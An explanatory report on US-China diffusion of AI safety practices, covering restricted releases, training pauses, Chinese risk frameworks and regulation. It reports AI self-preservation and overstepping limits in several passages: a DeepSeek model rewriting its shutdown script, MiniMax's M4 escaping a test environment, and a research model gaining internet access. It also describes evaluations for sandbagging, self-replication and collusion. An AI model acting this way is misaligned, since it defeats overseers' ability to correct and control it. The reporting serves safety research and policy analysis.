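| Tactical weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines | Do the same |
| Strategic bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| New missiles | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | Halt a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
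| Command | Put strategic forces under one commander | Do the same |

The match was close, but Gorbachev didn't take up everything Bush had asked for, and Washington wasn't prepared to negotiate the binding treaty on tactical weapons that Gorbachev wanted. Still, the cuts were large. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, finds that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Estimates of the tactical weapons withdrawn by both sides range from about 17,000 (NTI, a non-profit group) to at least 25,000 (Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*).

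Both governments already wanted to make many of these cuts. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts, which the Soviet leadership shared, about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Sokov and Potter describe an attempt by an armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan to seize some of these weapons. The Soviet economy was also collapsing, and an official estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Bidgood and Revill add that both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals, and that Bush had explained his plan to Gorbachev by telephone before announcing it on television. Some of Gorbachev's advisers still doubted that the offer was genuine.

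Neither side could check the other's cuts properly, and they soon disagreed about what they had promised. The Americans took "central storage" to mean depots far from the missiles and ships, while the Russians meant any depot run by the responsible department of the defence ministry, even one at a naval base. In 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the pledges. But it kept reducing its stockpile, and in 2018 it said the pledges remained "fully relevant".

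The 1991 case therefore supports a modest version of Osgood's theory. Bush's example gave Moscow a good occasion for cuts it had its own reasons to make, and saved both governments years of negotiation. The case is much weaker evidence on whether an example can persuade a rival that would rather not cut back.

Osgood wanted the first steps to be small and reversible, so that they would be safe to take. But Bidgood and Revill conclude from the historical record that a rival is more likely to respond to steps that require real sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because steps that give up little look like propaganda. They also suspect that restraint works best once a weapon's development has levelled off. Both points are discouraging for AI, because models are improving quickly and most of the restraint so far has been easy to reverse.

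### What AI companies held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to secure their own software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Rivals could see from this that a company can withhold a dangerous capability from general release for two months and still sell models of that class.

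OpenAI paused training twice. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. These pauses had obvious weaknesses as signals to China. They were short, the September one was a response to OpenAI's own accident, and a rival could not easily confirm from outside that training had stopped. Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted more time for safeguards, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

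Chinese developers did become more cautious in the autumn, beginning with the limits that Moonshot says it put on Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will test every model that it plans to publish without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters don't travel with the weights. Liu describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each risk:

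- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes its ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model, but not the frontier models that companies offer through controlled channels. DeepSeek requires further analysis, stricter safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee with at least seven members.
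- **L3:** The model equals or beats those frontier models. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

Under these tiers, DeepSeek's caution depends on what other companies release. If even one competitor publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 and face fewer checks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the upper benchmark as the leading closed models that developers can reach over the internet, so DeepSeek's models should reach the strictest tier sooner when an American company withholds its strongest model from developers. This is passive coordination through a company's rules, though DeepSeek may not have intended it.

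MiniMax went further with its M4 model. It removed some abilities from the public version and will offer them separately to a limited set of research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. This closely resembles Anthropic's release of Mythos. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly also added restrictions against misuse. All of these measures concern what a company releases and to whom, and neither Ma nor Liu reports that a Chinese developer has paused training.

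### Imitation or convergence?

Two companies may adopt the same precaution because one copied the other or because both ran into the same danger. Companies faced many of the same dangers in 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests that summer.

How capable a company's own model was when the company acted can help show whether it was imitating a competitor or had reached the same conclusion independently. An imitator might restrict a fairly harmless model because a respected competitor had restricted a dangerous one, while a company acting independently would wait until its own tests alarmed it. MiniMax looks more like an independent case. It strengthened its own systems because it found that M4 could attack them, break published encryption schemes and escape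 from a test environment.

DeepSeek also had domestic reasons for its policy. About a week before it was published, the Beijing group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liu's discussion of the policy alongside the American delays shows only that a Chinese journalist saw a resemblance, not that the delays influenced DeepSeek. OpenAI described its pause in detail 15 days before DeepSeek's announcement, which is very little time to design a risk policy and set up a committee.

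Shared details are better evidence of copying than timing. Two engineers working independently might both decide to test for hacking skill, but they would be less likely to choose the same odd threshold or list of categories. DeepSeek's four risks are almost exactly the four in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also calls them "systemic" risks. Some foreign influence is therefore likely, perhaps through Chinese frameworks that drew on foreign ones, but the overlap points to European regulators as much as to American companies.

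The case for imitation would be stronger if Chinese companies in close contact with foreign researchers adopted a safeguard earlier than equally capable companies without such contact. It would also be stronger if an American company dropped a safeguard and Chinese companies soon did the same, with no new evidence about the danger. Historians can say why Gorbachev matched Bush because an adviser's diary and an official's memo on the savings have survived, but nobody outside DeepSeek or MiniMax has seen comparable records from those companies.

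For now, the companies' own test results and pressure from Chinese evaluators explain the timing of their caution better than the American pauses do. Foreign examples probably had more influence on the form of that caution, such as MiniMax's decision to reserve certain abilities for selected institutions. That decision may also have another explanation, because a government that wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool at home would favour the same arrangement.

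### Free riding

Critics of unilateral restraint object that a rival can benefit from it without restraining itself, as the United States did when it kept testing nuclear weapons during Gorbachev's moratorium. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly enlarged its own programme.

This objection is weak when applied to published safety methods. If a Chinese company adopts an American safeguard without giving anything back, its models become safer, which was the purpose of publishing. The company might save some research money and spend it on capability, but Sheehan's comparison of the gain in safety with the gain in power already accounts for this.

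Free riding is a more serious problem when one side gives up something valuable. Before Nixon renounced biological weapons, his advisers had told him that they were slow, unreliable and of little use to a country with a large nuclear arsenal. The United States therefore lost little military strength by the Soviet deception. A country that chooses only precautions it would want anyway loses little if its rival ignores them. Applying the same reasoning to a long halt in AI development would be reckless, because such a halt may be worthwhile only if the rival halts too.

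### Losing the lead

President Trump has rejected calls to slow down, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a slower pace but said on 6 December that American companies should not pause unless China did too, as Ma reports.

How much of its lead a company loses depends on what it holds back. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, less than a tenth of a four-month lead. Anthropic's delay of about two months would use up between a fifth and a half of a lead of four to nine months if it set the company back by the full two months. The real loss is probably smaller, because staff can continue other research while pretraining is delayed. A restricted release reduces sales, but it sets the developer back even less in capability because the developer can still use the model in its own work.

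Such figures support short delays for a definite purpose, but they also show why a leader can't repeat them indefinitely unless its rival does the same. Supporters of restricted releases also tend to overlook that when a company announces a model is too dangerous to sell, its competitors learn that such a model is possible, and some of them will try harder to build one.

### An example without an audience

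Leading by example works only if the other side is watching and does not assume bad faith. That suspicion exists. A laboratory director at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told Global Times that remarks like Amodei's turn security into a tool of zero-sum competition. In the same article, he praised the new Chinese restrictions as evidence of responsibility.

But Chinese scientists and companies are also an audience. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, argues that Xi doesn't set all of China's policy and that scientists help shape it. Companies also make some of their own decisions. Liu's readers learned about OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay from an article about DeepSeek, so Chinese businesspeople are evidently hearing about American restraint, whatever they think of it.

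Who proposes a standard also matters. Tong Zhao, an arms control scholar who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks that Russia and China now resist sensible proposals more strongly when they come from the United States. He suggests that countries outside the rivalry, particularly in the Global South, propose new standards and that the United States give up the credit. He expects results to take years. China still refuses a formal agreement with the United States on giving notice of missile launches, but it now gives notice of some, which Zhao attributes to other countries' long efforts to make the practice normal.

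## What China and other countries have learned from each other

Chinese institutions have borrowed openly from foreign safety work since 2024. Borrowing in the other direction is harder to find, even though China began regulating AI services earlier than most countries. The best evidence of norm diffusion, the spread of a standard of conduct from one country or company to others, comes from the safety policies that companies and ministries write, because readers can trace the footnotes, lists of risks and test software to their origins. A pause in training is weaker evidence, because outsiders can rarely tell why a company paused.

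### The Seoul commitments and a Chinese version

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define the level at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The companies also promised to publish their policies before a summit in Paris the following February.

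Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, was the only company from mainland China among the 16. The Chinese government did not join the governments' statement in Seoul, but *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treats Zhipu's signature as a sign that Chinese companies were still engaged. The framework for open-weight models that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI did not come out until November 2026, 21 months after the Paris deadline.

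More Chinese companies made safety commitments at home. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to China's industry ministry, published commitments with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about what their models can do, and research the risks of newer systems. Many of these commitments resemble those made in Seoul, but the one most likely to require a company to give up a product is missing. It was the promise to set risk thresholds and stop if a model reaches them.

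The resemblance doesn't prove that the Chinese companies copied the Seoul text. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024, a month before the summit. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on subjects such as telling users how a system works. The two sides already shared many worries, so the Chinese companies may have taken little more from Seoul than a format for stating them.

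### Red lines and yellow lines

In 2025, Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, introduced thresholds in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The notes to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, call the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose models.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early sign that a model could help cause such an outcome. Analysts place the lines by considering where the model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For a biological attack, the key ability might be correcting the laboratory mistakes that usually stop an amateur.

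The lines divide models into zones. A developer can release a green-zone model and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red-zone model should go no further until its developer has reduced the risk.

An American developer would recognise most of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of the safety frameworks that companies have published since 2023 include threat modelling, red-teaming and evaluations of dangerous abilities. Most of the frameworks focus on hacking, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

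The framework also covers large-scale persuasion and manipulation, which fits the concerns of the Chinese state. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he put deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability first, and did not mention human extinction. Developers outside China have addressed persuasion too. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had a category for it, and several other developers added sections on harmful manipulation in 2025.

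### Testing 18 models for seven risks

Shanghai AI Lab then applied the thresholds to real models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), published in July, it tested 18 models, nine of them American, eight Chinese and one French. It first measured their general ability on 12 benchmarks, then looked for seven kinds of danger.

| Risk | What the testers looked for | Result |
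|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Breaking into a server to find a hidden piece of text, and carrying out an attack without help | All models in the green zone |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pretending to share the developers' goals while pursuing others | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights and software to another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure, or deliberately doing badly in a test | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
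| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory procedures, and answering or refusing hazardous questions | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to have lower safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion, so the dangers were growing. The green result for hacking was also soon out of date. In August 2026, 13 months later, Z.ai withheld a model's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

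The evaluation contains clearer evidence of borrowing than any of the pledges. Shanghai AI Lab ran some of its tests on Inspect, free software made by Britain's AI Security Institute. This is stronger evidence than a shared interest in testing for deception, which two teams could develop independently. The lab's terms for suspicious behaviour, such as "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance, come from English-language safety research. The lab also drew on Chinese work. It used OpenCompass, a Chinese testing platform, for most of the general benchmarks, and took its guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", from Chinese researchers. The law holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph.

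The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 models and updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical tests. The first edition had included models from only two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The new one included models from six, though none from DeepSeek. The lab that ran the tests was becoming an outside examiner of its own country's industry, a role foreign testers can fill only in part.

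Liu and colleagues made the hacking tests harder, adding 17 scenarios for a total of 32. Models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. In other experiments, models became dishonest even on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up only 1 to 5 percent of their training data.

The February edition also tested remedies. A training method meant to protect models from manipulation cut the measured shift in their opinions by up to 62 percent without making them less capable. Written reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection to agents that change as they gather memories and tools. A developer in California could use either result without trusting anyone in Shanghai. Both also fit Sheehan's rule of thumb because they improve safety while adding little or no capability.

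### The government's own framework

The Chinese government has a separate document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, released in September 2024, as more a "toolbox" than a law. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. The government drafted it with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies, according to Lin (2025) in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

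*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) gives the fullest account of version 2.0, which pairs nearly 30 risks with technical remedies. Two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration released it: TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency centre.

Three of its additions bring it closer to foreign discussions of frontier risk:

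- **Weapons:** Extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Developers should keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data.
- **Loss of control:** Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. In an extreme situation they should have a circuit breaker or a single control that stops the system.
- **Open-weight models:** Flaws in a popular model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes.

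The third is the most surprising, because the government generally supports open models and had not discussed their dangers with this much authority before. But the remedy is limited to better assessment of how flaws spread, and doesn't require developers to pass a test before they publish weights.

Sheehan and Singer liken the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of America's standards agency, because both offer voluntary guidance that can feed into standards and regulation. They differ most in how quickly that happens. Within four months of releasing version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 had drafted a map of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. American guidance usually takes much longer to become binding, if it ever does.

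Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main readers are Chinese regulators and developers. The authorities released it at a domestic cybersecurity week, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different initiative. It could still be diplomacy, since it came with an official English translation and calls for sharing information on threats. If its main readers are Chinese, it is better evidence of learning, because officials have less reason to feign concern to an audience at home.

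The rules have continued to develop in 2026. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing released another updated risk framework in September while rejecting American proposals for a slower pace. Sheehan also mentions new safeguards for AI agents.

The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on who pays when AI causes harm. For software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous, and the standard is tougher for robots and other AI with a physical body. China did not follow the European Union, whose 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective program need not prove fault.

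### What Chinese developers now publish

In August, the Chinese company Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to its model GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, and it scored 84.5 percent on a test called CyberGym, ahead of two leading American models. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

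The arrangement resembles Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos four months earlier. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for as long as they use the most capable hacking models. Z.ai adopted the idea of giving defenders a head start but not the permanent registration requirement, which an open-weight developer can't maintain.

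Z.ai and Concordia turned this experience into general guidance in November. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the second edition of Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab's framework. That edition relies on identity checks, filters and supervision of customers, all of which a developer loses once it publishes the weights.

The adapted version's risk assessment is therefore based on what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model with further training, so its threshold for danger is lower than for a private model. It also considers society's resilience, such as whether companies that make DNA check their orders. A release is unacceptable when the danger exceeds society's capacity to absorb the harm. In the yellow zone, the developer can offer the model through its own service or to vetted researchers before deciding whether to release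 the weights.

This adaptation is thoughtful but has two weaknesses. The paper recommends an overall judgement rather than a test for each factor, so a company in a hurry can decide that society is resilient enough. Resilience also varies between countries, and published weights reach even the least prepared.

Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia's own shutdown tests raise doubts about this. The DeepSeek model misbehaved far more often without the provider's filters, which don't come with downloaded weights.

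The document shows how Chinese and foreign researchers exchange ideas. Concordia held workshops on the subject at a conference in Paris and, with the American non-profit FAR.AI, at another in Shanghai. The authors thank foreign researchers for comments and cite the UN's scientific panel, the *International AI Safety Report* and a statement of research priorities from Singapore. Foreign influence on the framework is therefore documented, though nobody can say what changes resulted from particular comments.

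In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counted twelve developers with a published framework, none of them a Chinese company. A year later, at least two Chinese companies had published one, Z.ai with Concordia and DeepSeek on its own, and Shanghai AI Lab had a framework and two rounds of test results. Moonshot and MiniMax have disclosed that they tested their own models for hacking ability, but they have described only what they found in particular models. At least four of the six leading Chinese developers have therefore published either a policy or some information about their tests.

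### An "intelligence explosion" in a Party journal

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This warning was more drastic than anything in the official frameworks. The concept of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start a rapid chain of improvement and leave human intelligence far behind.

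*Trump on superintelligence* (Jacques Thibodeau, 2026) describes disagreement about how much the article matters. Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Readers also dispute the key phrase, which some Chinese readers take to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article doesn't call for slowing down.

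A few months earlier, in May, Qiushi had published different advice in an article by Yu Xiaohui, head of a state research academy for information technology. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026) presented faster AI development as a strategic question for the country and credited the point to Xi Jinping. The journal evidently publishes both positions, and a Chinese official who wanted faster development could quote Yu.

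The November article makes the danger easier to discuss in public. Officials and company staff take a political risk when they raise a subject the Party has not discussed, and a passage in Qiushi gives them something to cite. The article would be stronger evidence of policy if a similar warning appeared in an official account of a Politburo meeting, or if TC260 began to write a standard for AI that improves itself. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are moving towards such AI. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

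### Does the Western playbook work in China?

Thibodeau's article was a sequel to a post titled *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*. One reason he gives in the sequel is that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, which he suspects affects how they think about risk. A company that expects AI to match people will worry about misuse and jobs, but has less reason to prepare for a system that could outwit its makers.

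Chinese companies may also think that the danger does not apply to them yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the kind of risk that worried American developers, and suggested that Chinese companies may need to speed up (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). This argument weakens as Chinese models improve. MiniMax found that its model could attack the company's own systems, which suggests that some Chinese models already pose this kind of risk.

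Another obstacle is Chinese confidence that the state could stop a dangerous system. American researchers fear a system that nobody can stop, but in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing's hypothetical response is simpler: cut the power, shut down the internet and detain the people responsible. A government with such powers could act faster than most, but shutting down the internet in China would not stop a copy of an open-weight model running on a server abroad.

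Safety research also depends on funding for unpopular ideas. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution concludes in *Nathan Goes to China* that Western AI safety grew largely out of small non-profits, whose founders could persuade one rich donor to fund ten years of work on an odd question. China has no comparable sector. He also says that American debate focuses on what the most dangerous users could do with an open model, while Chinese regulation covers the service that a company builds around the model. He thinks the Chinese view makes some sense, because hardly anyone can run a trillion-parameter model on a laptop.

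That contrast was sharper before November. Tse and colleagues ask the worst-case question in full, and a Chinese company helped write their answer. They also accept part of the Chinese argument, since they expect the largest models to be most useful to attackers with money and expertise. Concordia, a social enterprise, does some of the work that non-profits do in America. It contributed to both the Shanghai thresholds and the open-weight framework, so much of the apparent spread of ideas into China depends on this one organisation.

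Distrust limits how much one country's example can influence another. China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called them a "Cold War playbook" (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Engineers can be just as suspicious. In September, a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, published a personal blog post that went viral (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone cheaply, and particularly did not want Anthropic to control it. He also felt he had no choice but to join the race, because other companies would build the same models if he slowed down. An American advocate of restraint would probably agree with his description of the problem but still fail to persuade him.

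Chinese readers are paying attention to Western warnings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four American publications on advanced AI. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and the scenario *AI 2027* were the most popular. Each was covered in over 20 articles and probably reached more than a million readers. About 85 percent of the sources took no position on the arguments, and many summarised them faithfully.

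They were less faithful on competition between the United States and China, which all four publications discuss at length but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned. The figure for Amodei's essay was 18 percent. A financial news service translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. According to the study, editors probably made these cuts themselves, since the originals are freely available in China.

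The omissions may have helped the safety arguments spread, because readers who never see the hostile passages have less reason to reject the rest. But they also leave Chinese readers with a poor understanding of how American AI safety advocates view China. Someone who reads in the censored version that Amodei is worried about AI may well feel deceived if they later learn that he supports chip controls against China.

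Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, offers a way past the distrust. He argues that AI safety has to become a domestic priority in China, as climate change did, rather than a foreign demand. Climate change was a low priority there until the late 2000s, according to Chan. He argues that Chinese policymakers now genuinely believe in the danger, because energy security alone would not explain the change in a country with plenty of coal. The analogy is imperfect because clean energy gave China a huge export industry and AI safety offers nothing as profitable. But it fits the record so far. Chinese institutions have adopted foreign tests, categories and release methods, which they can present as their own work. They have refused the request to slow down, which they could not present that way.

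### How China's AI rules work

China has more experience than any other country in making companies register and test AI services. According to Carr (2026), *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Amodei's plan to slow AI development overlooks this experience. The plan starts with rules in democratic countries and brings in China at the end, as if China had no rules. If Western advocates of regulation overlook the Chinese system so completely, they have probably learned little from it.

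China requires companies to register their algorithms and carry out security assessments if they offer the Chinese public a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people. The requirement has applied to recommendation algorithms since 2022 and to chatbots since August 2023. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt. This is a serious gap for frontier risk, because a developer uses its most capable model internally before anyone else sees it.

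A 2024 TC260 standard sets out how companies should test chatbots before release. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from discrimination to attacks on the political system. It then samples at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a second set of questions. A third set contains legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5 percent of those, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

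Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, sound and video to carry a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden label and mark posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Sheehan calls the system "end-to-end" because it covers the companies that make the content as well as those that spread it.

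**Companion chatbots** imitate a friend or partner. Draft rules from December 2025 would require these services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over if a user talked about suicide, and children would need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship.

### Which foreign rules resemble them

Each of these rules has a relative abroad, but the order in which they appeared varies.

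| Chinese rule | Closest foreign rule | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of algorithms and chatbots | Developers of very large models must notify the European Commission, from August 2025 | China |
| Testing before release | President Biden's order of October 2023 that developers report safety tests, which President Trump revoked | China, by two months |
| Visible and hidden labels | The European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, both of 2024 | Europe proposed disclosure of deepfakes in 2021; China and California settled on two kinds of label at about the same time |
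| Break reminders and suicide protocols | New York and California laws of 2025, with reminders every three hours | United States |

Dates alone can't establish that one government copied another, and the details mostly suggest that the rules developed separately. China's registration requirement depends on a service's influence over the public, while Europe's depends on the amount of computing used in training. Biden's order concerned dangerous abilities, whereas the Chinese tests mainly concern what a chatbot says. A lawmaker copying the Chinese rules would probably have kept more of their structure.

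Labelling AI-generated content is the area where China is most likely to have influenced other countries' rules. In October 2025, seven months after China published its final labelling rules, California passed a law that will require large platforms to check files for hidden data about their origin. But Western media and technology companies had been developing a standard for such data since 2021, and the law could easily have come from their work.

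The companion rules look more like China learning from America. A reminder after a fixed number of hours is a fairly specific requirement, and the American laws had it first. But China has limited children's time on video games for years, so its regulators didn't need New York's example to think of it. All three governments may also have been responding to the same tragedies, because stories about chatbots and suicide were widely reported in 2025.

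### What depends on censorship and state power

Sheehan argues that the United States should study the technical and administrative mechanisms of China's regulation but not copy the regulation as a whole, because much of it conflicts with American values on free speech and limits on state power.

Testing methods and censorship are sometimes entangled, but in the testing standard they are fairly easy to separate. An American agency could require 2,000 questions on weapons and hacking, set a pass mark, and add legitimate questions that the model must answer. It could not require a chatbot to respect the political system, because courts would almost certainly find this unconstitutional. The agency's test would still only measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place.

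Labelling also relies on state power, though less obviously. A Chinese user may ask for content without a visible label if the company explains the user's responsibilities and keeps a record for at least six months. The authorities can safely allow this because Chinese internet accounts are tied to real identities, so anyone who misuses the exception can be found. A country with anonymous accounts could adopt the labels, but some people would remove them and never be caught.

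Registration depends most on the political setting. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it can cover threats to the Party as well as to the public. A regulator with such a broad mandate can delay a chatbot for reasons unrelated to accidents. Companies comply quickly because they have little chance of winning a dispute in court, which helps explain why the system works so smoothly.

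The speed of Chinese standards has a similar explanation, but only in part. TC260 brings companies, universities and government laboratories together to write a standard, tries it out and revises it within a year or two. Sheehan thinks this flexibility let China regulate without dramatically slowing its industry. The method doesn't require a one-party state, and the American standards agency already works with outside experts. But the agency can't make companies follow the resulting standards unless Congress gives it the authority.

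## Official talks between the United States and China

Governments need official dialogue, also known as Track I, to learn each other's intentions and agree on statements that both will stand by. Published work isn't enough for this, though engineers and regulators can borrow from a rival's without meeting anyone. American and Chinese officials have publicly described only two of their meetings as dialogues on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. The two countries' presidents have also discussed AI at at least four meetings since November 2024.

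### What talks can do

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that American and Chinese officials start a dialogue by comparing how each side tests its models for extreme risks, including how it organises the teams that try to make a model misbehave before release. He argues that neither side should explain the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from a model, or pass on specialist knowledge of biology. He also wants American officials to prepare with the leading developers, so that nobody reveals a trade secret by accident.

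A dialogue also gives each government someone to ask when a software flaw looks like a backdoor or an accident looks like an attack. The answer may be a lie, but unlike a scholar's opinion, it commits the government that gives it, and experts on the other side can compare it with what they already know. Officials who meet regularly also learn before a summit which wording both leaders could accept.

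Talks let each government reassure the other or show it evidence of danger. But they can't reveal whether a government is keeping its promises or force a company in either country to do anything, and they don't change what a country gains by racing alone unless they lead to a deal that does.

Specialists disagree about how ambitious these talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society doesn't expect arms control, but thinks the two governments could define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that both plans go too far for now. It recommends that technical staff from the relevant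 agencies meet often, exchange methods and contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. The two sides would not trade concessions.

This modest version is close to Sheehan's idea of AI safety in parallel. It is easy to start but also easy to abandon, because a government that joined to get something else, such as chips, may lose interest if it can't get that through the dialogue.

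### Geneva and Lima, 2024

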